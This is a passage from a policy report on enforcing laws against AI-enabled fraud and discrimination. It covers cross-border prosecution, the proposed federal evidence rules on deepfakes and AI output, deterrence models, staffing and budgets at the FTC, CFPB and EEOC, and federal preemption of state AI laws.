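Even complete logs identify only an account. The caller may have registered with a stolen card, hidden his location and shared a computer with colleagues. Prosecutors would need other evidence linking him to the account, such as login times that match his shifts or a message in which he boasts about the call. If he had used an AI agent to make the call, they would also have to trace the agent's actions back to his instruction. The case against James Strahler was much easier to prove because he knew his victims and had installed the AI tools on his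 own phone.

### Arresting a suspect abroad

The FBI cannot search an office in Noida, India, but it can ask the Indian government for evidence under a mutual legal assistance treaty, an agreement by which governments gather evidence for each other's criminal cases. Such requests often take months. The United States has faster arrangements with Britain and with Australia, which let investigators on each side order some data directly from companies on the other.

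Joint operations can work better than formal requests. In December 2025, India's Central Bureau of Investigation and the FBI broke up a network in Noida that had defrauded more than 600 Americans by posing as technical support staff and government agents. Indian officers arrested six people. In complaints to IC3, victims reported more than $48.7 million in losses, a total that the FBI says encouraged the Indian agency to pursue the case. The grandmother's complaint, combined with several hundred others, could help prompt a similar investigation.

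The two countries carried out 13 such operations in 2025, leading to about 175 arrests. Americans made more than 80,000 complaints that year about fake technical support and government impersonation, though many of the calls behind these complaints came from elsewhere. The FBI doesn't give the number of convictions, so it is hard to judge how well the cases hold up after the arrests.

An Indian prosecution would need evidence from the United States. The grandmother would have to give a statement, her bank would have to produce its records, and the cloning company's logs would have to reach the Indian court in a form it accepts. The FBI has conducted hundreds of interviews to support cases of this kind. The alternative is to extradite the caller to the United States for trial, but governments seldom attempt that in a case involving $9,000.

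In some places, local police offer little help. The FBI attributes most cryptocurrency investment scams to criminal organisations in Southeast Asia that use trafficked people as forced labour. A task force based in Washington is investigating compounds in Cambodia, Laos and Burma and trying to shut down the American internet services and social media accounts they rely on. These shutdowns may interrupt the fraud without bringing anyone to court.

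American prosecutors can more easily reach the people who handle the money in the United States. In November 2025, a San Diego elder-crime task force with more than 100 officers made arrests and carried out searches targeting alleged members and associates of an international network. The FBI used IC3 complaints to identify more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims, who had lost over $40 million. In the voice-clone case, the friend with the bank account may well be the only person who stands trial.

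Child exploitation cases cross borders even more often. In 2025, 77% of CyberTipline reports concerned users outside the United States, and NCMEC has arrangements to pass reports to police in 170 countries and territories.

### Whether the prosecutor must prove that AI was used

Wire fraud does not depend on how the caller produced the voice, so a prosecutor without the logs to prove it was cloned would be wise to leave AI out of the case. A prosecutor who tells the jury the voice was cloned but cannot prove it gives the defence an easy chance to attack a claim that the charge does not require.

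Harsher penalties for using AI would give prosecutors more to prove. Under the AI Fraud Deterrence Act, a prosecutor seeking the higher maximum fine would have to show that AI had assisted the fraud. In the grandmother's case, this could mean paying an expert to examine evidence from India just to increase the fine.

In cases involving child sexual abuse images, prosecutors who do not rely on obscenity law may have to prove that the image is not wholly AI-generated. The easiest way to do this is to identify the child.

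### Recordings that may be fake

Suppose prosecutors charge the friend in federal court. On her phone they find a voice message, apparently from her to the caller, in which she asks whether "the old lady" has gone to the police. She tells the court that someone made the message with AI.

Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets a low standard for admitting the message. The prosecutor needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find it genuine, and the jury then decides whether it is. Somebody who knows the friend's voice could identify it, but they could be mistaken, as the grandmother was when she thought she recognized her grandson's voice.

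The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has drafted a new Rule 901(c) for this situation, which *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out in two steps. The friend would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI had fabricated the message. If she did, the prosecutor would have to show the judge that the message was more likely genuine than not. At that stage, a witness who recognised her voice would not ordinarily be enough, but records showing that her phone had recorded and sent the message that evening probably would be.

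The first step prevents defendants from forcing an inquiry into every recording just by calling it fake. This tactic can succeed because jurors know that convincing fakes exist, an effect lawyers call the "liar's dividend". But the first step could be expensive for an innocent defendant, who may need a forensic expert before the judge will look into the matter.

The committee decided in May 2026 that it did not need to adopt the rule yet, and is keeping the draft in reserve. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The low number is a sensible reason to wait, but it leaves out any fakes that nobody noticed.

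One judge who responded to the survey described a case that shows the risk. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the draft rule, recounts how an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that led to a federal indictment in Texas. Prosecutors later dropped the charges, and the informant was sentenced for obstruction of justice. Nobody has established that AI produced the recordings. The court never ruled on whether they were authentic, so a search of published decisions on deepfakes would not have found the case.

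Canadian courts are handling the problem with their existing rules. The Canadian Judicial Council has advised judges not to accept a claim that evidence is fake just because the technology exists, but also not to dismiss the claim without looking at the other evidence. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes an Ontario case in which the defence alleged that police body-camera footage had been manipulated. The court accepted that deepfakes were improving but rejected the allegation because nothing supported it. Ontario is also drafting rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes for civil cases (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*).

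### Evidence that AI produces

Prosecutors may also want to use AI openly. Suppose a program compares the voice message with a sample of the friend's speech and reports a 96% match. If a voice expert relies on that result in court, Rule 702 requires the judge to check that the method is reliable. If the prosecution instead calls an officer who ran the program but knows nothing about it, Rule 702 does not clearly apply.

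A proposed Rule 707 would close this gap. The party offering the result would have to show that the result rests on sufficient data and that the program uses reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert under the version the committee revised in May 2026. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing tests showing a low error rate. The other side would also have to receive notice before trial.

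The rule would mainly protect defendants, who can cross-examine an expert but not a program. It would also apply to software meant to detect deepfakes. If the friend offered a detector's score to show that the message was fake, she too would need to prove that the detector worked.

In public comments, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Other commenters saw no problem that needed a rule. One witness in U.S. Courts' *Hearing Schedule and Testimony Packet* (2026) reported finding no case, as of January 2026, in which anyone had tried to offer generative AI's conclusions without an expert. The two sides were partly discussing different things, since facial recognition is AI but not generative AI. Most commenters thought the original term, "machine-generated"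 evidence, was too broad, and the committee replaced it with "artificial intelligence".

The proposal has since stalled:

- In June 2025, the committee that oversees all the federal rules approved Rule 707 for public comment, which ran from August 2025 to February 2026.
- In May 2026, the evidence committee decided not to recommend it for the time being. The senior committee agreed in June and returned it for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a law firm's analysis.
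- The proposals that U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026) opened for comment in August include neither Rule 707 nor Rule 901(c).
- The evidence committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether either rule was necessary, as LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* explains.
- By early November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the work, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

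Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 could not take effect for more than three years, even if the committee revived it immediately. Until then, each judge will have to decide how far the existing rules apply. Some will probably require an expert, but if a judge does not, the defendant may face a number that nobody in the courtroom can explain.

### Decisions that nobody reports

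The grandmother knew that someone had taken her money, but people whom an automated system treats unfairly often don't know it, so they have nothing to report. In the warehouse example, the hiring software invited 45 women to an interview, but it would have invited 90 if it had selected women at the same rate as men. The other 45 women can't tell that they lost an interview, because they received the same rejection email as applicants who had no chance of getting the job.

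Federal law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, but an employer generally doesn't have to explain a rejection. To make a useful complaint, one of these women would have to suspect that software had rejected her and then compare her treatment with that of hundreds of strangers. The employer and its software supplier hold that information, if anyone has kept it. The rejection Derek Mobley received in the middle of the night was an unusually good clue that software had made the decision.

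A small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that hiring software is fair. Enforcers who rely on complaints will mostly see fraud, and will miss discrimination unless they can demand a company's records without waiting for a complaint. A legislature could help by requiring employers to tell applicants when software screens them and to record the results by sex, race and age. These duties would apply before anyone proved harm, but they would fall on employers and would not restrict how developers build the software.

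### Training police, prosecutors and judges

Some cases fail because an official doesn't know what to ask for or how to interpret the evidence. The officer who takes the grandmother's report should tell her to call her bank at once and file a complaint with IC3. A detective has to ask the cloning service to preserve its logs before it deletes them, and a prosecutor has to draft a warrant that covers uploaded audio and typed prompts as well as emails. The judge needs to understand that a 96% match does not mean there is a 96% chance that the friend is guilty.

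Several organisations teach these skills. The National White Collar Crime Center, a nonprofit that helped the FBI set up IC3 in 2000, trains state and local investigators in online and financial crime. The Secret Service teaches police, prosecutors and judges about digital evidence at the National Computer Forensics Institute in Alabama. The National District Attorneys Association trains local prosecutors, and the National Association of Attorneys General trains lawyers who work for the states. The EU's police training agency, CEPOL, runs courses on cybercrime, and the College of Policing sets training standards for England and Wales. NCMEC trains police in the United States and abroad to respond to CyberTipline reports.

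Perault sensibly suggests that prosecutors may need technical training, but neither attendance figures nor a simple comparison between police forces can show whether training leads to more convictions. Forces that send officers on courses or set up cybercrime units probably take online crime more seriously already, and might have brought more cases anyway. The San Diego arrests show what a specialist task force can do with hundreds of linked complaints, but it is unclear how many of those suspects ordinary detectives would have caught.

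A fairer test would be to train police forces at different times, in random order, and compare how often the complaints they handle lead to preserved evidence, charges and convictions. The FBI figures cannot be used for this comparison because they count complaints, frozen money and arrests without following each complaint to a verdict. Training seems most likely to help with preserving logs, where a letter sent quickly can save evidence that would otherwise be lost. It would help much less when the suspect is in a country whose police will not cooperate.

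## Staff, budgets and the chance of being caught

Better training helps investigators win cases, but the number of cases an agency can bring depends largely on how many investigators it has. Federal figures show that the FTC, the CFPB and the EEOC have all shrunk since 2024, which supports a16z's complaint that enforcement agencies lack staff. But the CFPB has brought far fewer cases than its remaining staff could have handled, and a bigger budget would not have changed that.

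### How overload weakens deterrence

Suppose a state requires voice-cloning companies to check that the owner of a voice has consented. Companies break the rule 1,000 times a year, the attorney general has enough staff for 100 cases, and each case ends in a $50,000 penalty. If every violation is equally likely to lead to a case, each has a 10% chance of being penalized and costs the company $5,000 on average. A company that would save $8,000 by skipping the check has a financial reason to skip it, but a company that would save $3,000 does not.

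If AI makes cloning so cheap that violations triple while the attorney general's staff stays the same, the average penalty per violation falls to about $1,667, and the company that saves $3,000 profits from the violation. To restore the original deterrent, the attorney general would have to bring 300 cases, or the legislature would have to raise the penalty to $150,000.

| Situation | Violations | Cases | Chance of a case | Penalty | Average cost of a violation |
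|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Violations triple | 3,000 | 100 | 3.3% | $50,000 | $1,667 |
| Cases triple too | 3,000 | 300 | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Penalty triples instead | 3,000 | 100 | 3.3% | $150,000 | $5,000 |
| Nobody responds and more companies join in | 4,000 | 100 | 2.5% | $50,000 | $1,250 |

The last row illustrates an argument that Mark Kleiman, a scholar of crime policy, made in *When Brute Force Fails* (2009). When enforcers are overloaded, each new offence slightly lowers the risk of being caught for the others, which encourages more people to offend. Here the lower risk gives companies that would save between $1,667 and $5,000 a reason to break the law. If they add 1,000 violations, the average cost falls again, which encourages still more companies to do the same. Kleiman pointed out that the process also works in reverse,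 so a burst of extra enforcement can reduce offending to a level that the usual staff can handle. This is a good reason to hire investigators before a wave of offences begins, because reversing a wave takes more investigators than preventing one.

The model fits a company that compares costs better than someone like James Strahler, who went back to harassing women after police had charged him twice. Even companies have to guess their chance of facing a case, because they rarely know how many violations go unpunished. The model also treats every violation as separate, although one company may commit hundreds that a single lawsuit could stop. It leaves out legal fees, bad publicity, prison and honesty, and it assumes that defendants can pay.

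AI also changes how much an offender can gain. If software cuts the cost of a fraudulent phone call from $5 to 5 cents, more calls are worth making even if the police catch the same share of callers.

### Certainty and severity

In the table, tripling the cases and tripling the penalty have the same effect. The economist Gary Becker, whose article *Crime and Punishment* (1968) is the source of this kind of model, observed that raising the penalty is cheaper, because catching people takes staff while a larger fine costs the government almost nothing. At the extreme, the attorney general in the original example could bring one case a year and demand $5 million. Becker also noted that people with experience of the courts thought the chance of conviction mattered more than the punishment. In his model, that would be true if offenders enjoyed taking risks.

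Later research mostly supports the people with experience of the courts. *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. Nagin added that the evidence on certainty is almost entirely about the chance of arrest, not what happens afterwards.

Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, apply Nagin's finding to AI and suggest that governments may gain more from investing in monitoring and detection than from raising penalties. They also think a well-publicised case may matter more for how it affects others' perception of the risk than for its effect on the defendant.

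Nagin's research gives good reason to doubt that heavier penalties will work, but it is weaker evidence that hiring investigators will deter online fraud. Much of his evidence comes from police patrols and street crime, where a thief can see the officer on the corner. A scam caller in Noida doesn't know how many agents the FBI has, so he would have to hear about arrests to be deterred by them.

The AI Fraud Deterrence Act tries to deter fraud with harsher penalties. If a fraudster has one chance in 1,000 of being convicted and paying the maximum fine, the bill's higher maximum for wire fraud would raise his expected fine from $250 to $1,000, still much less than the $9,000 he took from the grandmother. Convicting four fraudsters in every 1,000 and fining them the current maximum would produce the same expected fine and stop three more fraudsters.

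### Federal staff and caseloads

The FTC's numbers below come from two of its annual budget requests to Congress, the *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* and the *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*. The CFPB's come from Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Workforce Restructuring Plan* (2026) and from *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, a review that GAO, Congress's audit office, published on 1 December 2026. The EEOC's come from AFGE (a union that represents its staff), Bloomberg Law's *House Republicans Propose $55 Million Funding Cut for EEOC* (2026) and the employment law firm Littler (2026). Years are federal fiscal years, which end on 30 September, and staff numbers are mostly full-time equivalents.

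| Agency | Staff before | Staff since | Money | New cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC | 1,292 in 2024 | 1,224 in 2025 | $425.7 million in 2025, $383.6 million in 2026 | 43 federal consumer-protection lawsuits in 2024, 40 in 2025 |
| CFPB | 1,723 authorised for 2025 | 1,174 by March 2026 | Capped at $466.8 million for 2026 | One under its new priorities, against 8 to 56 a year historically |
| EEOC | 2,246 in 2024 | A historic low in 2026 | $435 million in 2026 | About 97 lawsuits in 2026 |

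About half of the FTC's staff work on competition. The agency budgets for 583 people in consumer protection, including 75 on marketing practices, 71 on privacy and 69 on advertising. It has no unit devoted to AI, and the lawyers who handle AI cases also handle gym contracts, concert tickets and children's data. In 2025 the FTC received 9.2 million reports from the public and filed 49 consumer-protection complaints, including nine in its own administrative court. That is roughly one complaint for every 188,000 reports, though the ratio exaggerates the shortage of enforcement because many reports concern unwanted calls and a single case can cover millions of customers.

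FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has raised his estimate of how many staff the agency needs. In May 2025 he told a House panel that "we can accomplish the mission with 1,100 employees", according to Godoy of Reuters. That would have been the agency's smallest staff in ten years. Congress then gave the FTC the $383.6 million it had requested for a staff of that size. Ferguson later told MLex (2026), "I just need the bodies," and by June 2026 he was seeking $426.7 million and 1,183 staff.

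Ferguson said that consumer cases used to be inexpensive but now all need expert witnesses and terabytes of data. AI cases are likely to need both. For example, the FTC's case against Workado relied on independent tests of the company's tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but the FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time in those tests.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act gave the FTC a new duty while the agency was shrinking. In its 2026 request, the FTC estimated that enforcing the Act would cost $10 million in the first year, with $4 million for 19 employees and $6 million for systems to store sensitive evidence. The same request would have cut consumer-protection staff from 583 to 551.

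### A shortage of cases at the CFPB

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, funds the CFPB up to a legal limit. In July 2025 Congress cut that limit from 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 expenses, adjusted for inflation, to 6.5%. Banking Dive reported that the new limit is below the $526.4 million the Bureau paid its employees in 2025. The Bureau's leaders have since proposed keeping only 556 staff. The enforcement division, which had 254 authorised positions in 2025 and 137 people in early 2026, would keep 50. Jeff Sovern, a law professor quoted in Consumer Finance Monitor, calculated that the fair lending office would have four.

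A federal judge has put mass layoffs at the CFPB on hold until the Senate confirms a new director, under an agreement between the Bureau and its union (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). But according to GAO, 679 people, almost 40% of the workforce, retired or resigned voluntarily between January 2025 and July 2026.

The CFPB has brought only one case under its new priorities, and lack of staff does not explain why. In early 2026, its enforcement division had nearly twice as many people as the FTC budgets for marketing practices. The Bureau also dropped 57% of its existing enforcement cases and closed 83% of its ongoing examinations of financial companies, telling GAO that they did not match those priorities. Federal Reserve OIG's *Impacts of Certain CFPB Workforce and Contract Actions on Agency Operations* (2026), a review by the Bureau's inspector general,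 found that stop-work orders had temporarily halted all enforcement.

The Bureau's leaders would reply that lawsuits are the wrong measure. Their plan judges success by "issues resolved", such as a company voluntarily repaying its customers, instead of by cases that could last for years. That is a fair objection to judging an agency only by how often it sues, but a company has less reason to repay customers voluntarily once it no longer expects a lawsuit. The plan also rules out bias cases based solely on statistics, which are often the only evidence that a lending model treats one group worse than another.

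### Other enforcers

EEOC management expects to resolve fewer complaints because frontline staff have left, according to the union AFGE. The union has an interest in more hiring, but it takes this forecast from the agency's own budget request. It wants Congress to restore the 2024 staffing level, or at least the average of 2,012 employees from President Trump's first term.

The Justice Department's capacity is harder to measure because its public budget lists the Criminal Division as one unit and does not show how many prosecutors work on computer crime. In April 2025 the department disbanded its National Cryptocurrency Enforcement Team, although many frauds, like the one against the grandmother, end with a cryptocurrency transfer. It also broke up its Consumer Protection Branch that year and created an Enforcement and Affirmative Litigation Branch for civil cases. Government Executive (2026)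 reported that CFPB officials had told their enforcement staff that their work would move there in 2026, but that none of it had moved by January.

State attorneys general could make up for part of the federal decline, and a few have the technical staff to try. New York's office employs data scientists who work alongside its lawyers. Texas set up a privacy team in 2024 and soon afterwards won $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition, with help from private law firms. Such firms often work for a share of the proceeds, which lets a state bring an expensive case without hiring more staff but also draws states towards wealthy defendants.

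Most states have much smaller technical teams, and federal help is declining. According to GAO, the CFPB has stopped joining multistate examinations and withdrawn from joint enforcement with states. The CFPB also plans to focus less on companies that states have ample authority to supervise, but it has not said which ones.

In its 2023 *Fraud Strategy*, the British government estimated that fraud accounted for more than 40% of crime but received less than 1% of police resources. Fraud's share of resources need not match its share of crime, because investigating a murder takes far more police time than investigating a stolen card number, but a gap this large still means police can investigate very few frauds. The strategy promised 400 new posts for specialist investigators.

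Article 70 of the European Union's AI Act requires each member state to give its national authorities enough money and enough people who understand AI, data protection and fundamental rights, and to report on those resources every two years. Many governments missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming the authorities. Critics can cite the legal duty to fund enforcement, but that duty doesn't produce trained inspectors by itself.

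### What more staff would cost

The FTC's 2027 budget request includes $282.2 million to pay 1,183 people, or about $239,000 each including benefits. The agency has 438 people working directly on consumer protection, not counting support staff. Tripling that number, to match the tripling of violations in the example, would add about $209 million a year in pay and benefits, not including office space, computers and expert witnesses. For comparison, the agency returned nearly $318 million to consumers in 2025, and victims reported losing $893 million to AI-related crimes that year.

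These figures suggest that hiring would pay for itself, but the FTC presumably starts with its most promising cases, so the next 876 employees would probably recover less per person than the current ones. Research on ordinary policing gives a rough idea of the effect on crime. In *Are U.S. Cities Underpoliced?* (2018), the economists Aaron Chalfin and Justin McCrary estimated that 10% more police officers reduce violent crime by about 3.4% and property crime by about 1.7%. No comparable estimate exists for investigators of AI fraud, many of whose suspects live abroad.

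Agencies would also struggle to hire technical experts at government salaries. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a researcher at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, wants Congress to fund a programme that pays for students' AI education in exchange for federal service. *Shaping the AI Revolution* (Mittelsteadt, 2024) also proposes prizes for inventing forensic tools, such as software that identifies which model produced a fake. A good tool could help thousands of detectives, though not in cases where the fake was a phone call that nobody recorded.

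### Fees on industry

A legislature could charge AI companies for the cost of enforcement. The FTC already relies heavily on fees. Those paid by companies planning large mergers and by telemarketers using the Do Not Call list would cover 71% of its 2027 budget request.

Those fees save taxpayers money but do not give the agency a larger budget. Congress sets the total and subtracts the fees from what taxpayers contribute. In its 2026 request, the FTC expected to collect $31 million more in fees than the year before and still asked for $42 million less in total. A fee on AI companies would therefore add investigators only if Congress let the agency spend it on top of its usual budget. Funding from outside the annual budget does not guarantee stability either, since Congress nearly halved the cap on the CFPB's funding.

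A flat fee would burden small companies most, which is a16z's usual objection to regulation. A fee based on revenue would largely avoid this.

### Private lawsuits and whistleblowers

Private lawsuits can increase enforcement without more government staff, especially when a statute fixes the damages. Under the federal law on robocalls, a person can claim $500 for each illegal call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The FCC confirmed in 2024 that this law covers AI-generated voices. A company that illegally called 10,000 people with a cloned voice could therefore owe at least $5 million, which would give many lawyers a reason to take the case. Clearview AI, which built a facial recognition database from photographs it found online, agreed to a settlement worth about $50 million after people sued under privacy laws in Illinois and other states.

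However, lawyers have little reason to sue a caller nobody can find or a company with no money. Curl and Rozenshtein add that relying on lawsuits can leave out people who cannot afford a lawyer or whose losses are too small to justify a case. Class actions help with small losses, but only if the victims know that someone has harmed them, and the 45 women who lost interviews at the warehouse do not know.

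Rewards for whistleblowers address that problem more directly, because employees can see evidence that victims cannot. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the federal government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money. Such suits produced more than $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion the government recovered under the Act in 2024. A similar reward for exposing discriminatory software could raise the chance of detection considerably, although it would attract some weak claims from people hoping for a payment.

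### Choosing targets

An agency with few staff can start with the offenders who do the most damage. In 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds, to settle the FTC's claims that it had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent. The FTC would not have recovered as much from dozens of cases against small companies.

An agency can also pursue the businesses that many offenders depend on. Between 2021 and 2023, the FTC's Project Point of No Entry identified 24 internet telephone companies that were letting illegal robocalls into the United States. These companies had carried calls for about 307 telemarketing campaigns. The FTC warns such companies to stop and investigates those that refuse. Stopping one company can therefore interrupt about a dozen campaigns, though the callers can look for another carrier. The FTC has not shown how much the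 project reduced the total number of illegal calls. The Rytr reversal also limits how far the FTC can use this approach against suppliers of AI tools.

Kleiman recommended concentrating on one kind of offence at a time and telling offenders in advance. Suppose that 200 of the 3,000 consent violations involve children's voices, and the attorney general announces that all 100 cases will go to those violations first. The chance that one of them leads to a case rises to 50%, and their average cost rises to $25,000. If most companies stop and only 40 violations remain, the attorney general can prosecute all of them and use the other 60 cases on the next priority. The drawback is that the other 2,800 violations go unpunished in the meantime.

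Hawaii tested a related idea by giving people on probation a short but almost certain jail stay for each violation. In a randomised trial that Kleiman promoted, participants were 55% less likely than others on probation to be arrested for a new crime. A later trial at four sites in other states found no overall reduction in arrests. The idea is promising, but it may not work everywhere, and neither trial involved companies or online crime.

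### Investigators' own use of AI

AI can help investigators handle the volume of evidence, one of the problems Ferguson raised. The FTC's investigation data has been growing by about 15% a year, and the agency requested $3.2 million for 2026 to store and analyse it. Software that sorts documents or groups similar complaints could let the same number of lawyers handle more cases.

The clearest measured success is in payments, where the US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in 2024. That figure is the Treasury's own estimate and counts recovered money, not convicted offenders. But catching a bad payment early may help the victim more than a prosecution two years later.

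Michigan's experience is a warning against letting software decide who is guilty. Between 2013 and 2015, the state used an automated system to find people who had cheated on unemployment benefits. Officials later checked about 22,000 cases that the system had decided without human review and found that 93% of the accusations were wrong. By then, some people had already lost wages or tax refunds. An agency that uses AI to bring more cases also needs enough staff to check them, and paying that staff will offset some of the savings from automation.

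### Who has supported the budgets

Mittelsteadt has been the most consistent supporter of both parts of the argument. In one paper, he advises governments to regulate conduct instead of models and calls for the money, staff and tools to enforce the law. He also reports that a 2020 presidential order required federal agencies to identify which of their powers apply to AI, and that only 12% complied. That low rate is discouraging for a16z's proposal that agencies map how existing law works in AI cases, since Congress would have to pay for the work and check that it was done.

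A16z wants agencies to have more resources but does not say how much money that would take. It suggests that partnerships with private companies could supply some of the expertise. This would save money but could create a conflict of interest if those companies also sell AI. The roadmap mentions the FTC and the Justice Department but not the CFPB. In November 2024, a16z co-founder Marc Andreessen said on Joe Rogan's podcast that the CFPB terrorised financial companies and blocked startups that wanted to compete with banks. Someone can reasonably want more enforcement overall and less from one agency, but the CFPB is the main federal enforcer against many lenders that use AI, and a16z has not said who should replace it.

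The Trump administration's record on enforcement is mixed. Scott Bessent, who wants AI companies held liable for what they build, told CFPB staff to suspend most enforcement work during his few days as acting director in February 2025. The administration also sought the FTC's 2026 cuts. Ferguson told MLex that the low request reflected Republican unhappiness with the agency they had inherited. For 2027, the White House has requested more money for both the FTC and the EEOC, while House Republicans have proposed cutting the EEOC to $379.5 million. Meanwhile, the Justice Department has staffed a task force of lawyers that challenges state AI laws.

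Even the larger FTC request would bring staff back only to 1,183, which is 109 fewer than in 2024. It would leave every consumer-protection unit at the size the agency had planned before Congress cut its 2026 budget. The FTC's stated priorities for the money include online censorship, children's privacy and medical claims about gender treatment, as well as the TAKE IT DOWN Act, so much of it would go to cases unrelated to AI.

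## Where use ends and development begins

State attorneys general can make up for some of the lost federal enforcement staff only if federal law leaves them free to bring cases about AI. Several US proposals would let states punish harmful uses of AI but bar them from regulating how companies develop models. If Congress passes one, judges will have to decide whether each state law regulates use or development. That will be hard, because many state actions concern the design of a finished product, which is neither a user's conduct nor the training of a model.

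### The division a16z proposed

In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) proposed that Congress take charge of laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models, while states enforce their existing consumer-protection, criminal, civil rights and antitrust laws. Under the later a16z roadmap, Congress would lead on "model development" because models cross state lines. States could police harmful uses within their borders, including those that harm children or mental health, and Congress would confirm that state courts can still hear injury claims.

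The roadmap gives the states a larger role than Perault's earlier article did. If a chatbot gives a suicidal teenager dangerous advice, the earlier article might leave the matter to Congress because the chatbot is performing badly, but the roadmap lists children's safety among the states' responsibilities. The roadmap also supports some rules on how products work. It suggests that companies offer parental controls, tell minors that they are talking to an AI, and have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

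Under a constitutional doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause, courts can strike down state laws that burden interstate trade too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* advises states to regulate harmful uses within their borders instead of model development elsewhere, partly to reduce the risk of losing in court.

That risk is smaller than it once seemed. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all of the affected farms were in other states. A state can therefore often set conditions on products sold there, even if companies must change how they make them. Only an act of Congress would reliably keep states from regulating AI development.

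### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), issued on 11 December 2025, says that "50 different regulatory regimes" make compliance harder, particularly for startups. It told the Attorney General to create an AI Litigation Task Force within 30 days, solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Secretary to list "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list could lose part of their federal broadband money.

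The order does not distinguish between use and development. The task force can challenge any state AI law that conflicts with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. The only example the order names is Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which covered both businesses that used AI to decide who got a job or a loan and the developers of those systems. Under a16z's distinction, Colorado could have kept at least the part about use.

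The order exempts state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but only from the legislation it told the President's advisers to draft. The section on the task force contains no such exemption, so the task force could still sue over a child safety law.

The order cannot cancel a state law by itself. The task force, which the Justice Department set up in January 2026, has to persuade a judge that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with existing federal law. In April, the department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law. Colorado has since replaced that law with a milder one.

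### The White House framework of March 2026

In March 2026 the White House published its recommendations for a federal law. States would keep their general laws, including those on fraud, consumer protection and the protection of children, but they would face three limits:

- They could not regulate AI development, which the White House considers inherently interstate.
- They could not unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI.
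- They could not penalise developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models.

The limit on burdening lawful activity restricts the regulation of use, which a16z would leave to the states. Suppose a state bans cloning a living person's voice without consent. A human impressionist can usually imitate that voice lawfully, so a company could argue that the ban burdens a lawful activity just because it is done with AI. A state law requiring employers to tell applicants that software screens them could face the same objection, since screening applicants is lawful.

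The limit on penalties concerns who is responsible after a crime, whether or not the state has regulated development. In the voice-clone case, a state could not fine the firm that trained the speech model for the caller's fraud. It could still fine the small voice company for skipping consent checks, unless a court decided the company was also a developer. It is less clear whether "penalise" would cover damages that a jury awards to the grandmother.

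### The House draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act for comment. MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026) quotes the main clause, which would bar states from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The ban would expire after three years.

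The draft defines development as what a developer does with a model before deployment. This includes setting training goals, training or fine-tuning the model, and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. States would keep generally applicable laws, common law remedies such as negligence claims, and laws on use or deployment, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's office's *Section-by-Section Summary*. The draft would also raise the fines for fraud committed with AI.

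This is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025. But the draft would impose federal duties on developers, so it is not use-based regulation. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and pay licensed auditors to check them. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

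The official summary describes the banned state laws as "specifically targeting" development, while the clause itself uses "specifically regulating". The difference could matter in court because targeting implies a purpose, while a law may regulate development through its effects even if its text never mentions training.

Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects judges to look at a state law's effects. He relies on a 2012 Supreme Court case about a federal law that barred states from adding their own rules on how slaughterhouses operate. California had banned slaughterhouses from selling meat from pigs that could not walk, and argued that a ban on sales was not a rule on operations. The Court disagreed, because otherwise a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by calling it a ban on selling the meat. By the same reasoning, a state could not avoid the draft's limits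 by banning the sale of any model that a company had not trained in a certain way.

The two pork cases are consistent. California could set conditions on how farmers elsewhere kept their pigs because no federal statute prevented it, but a federal statute did prevent it from setting conditions on slaughterhouses.

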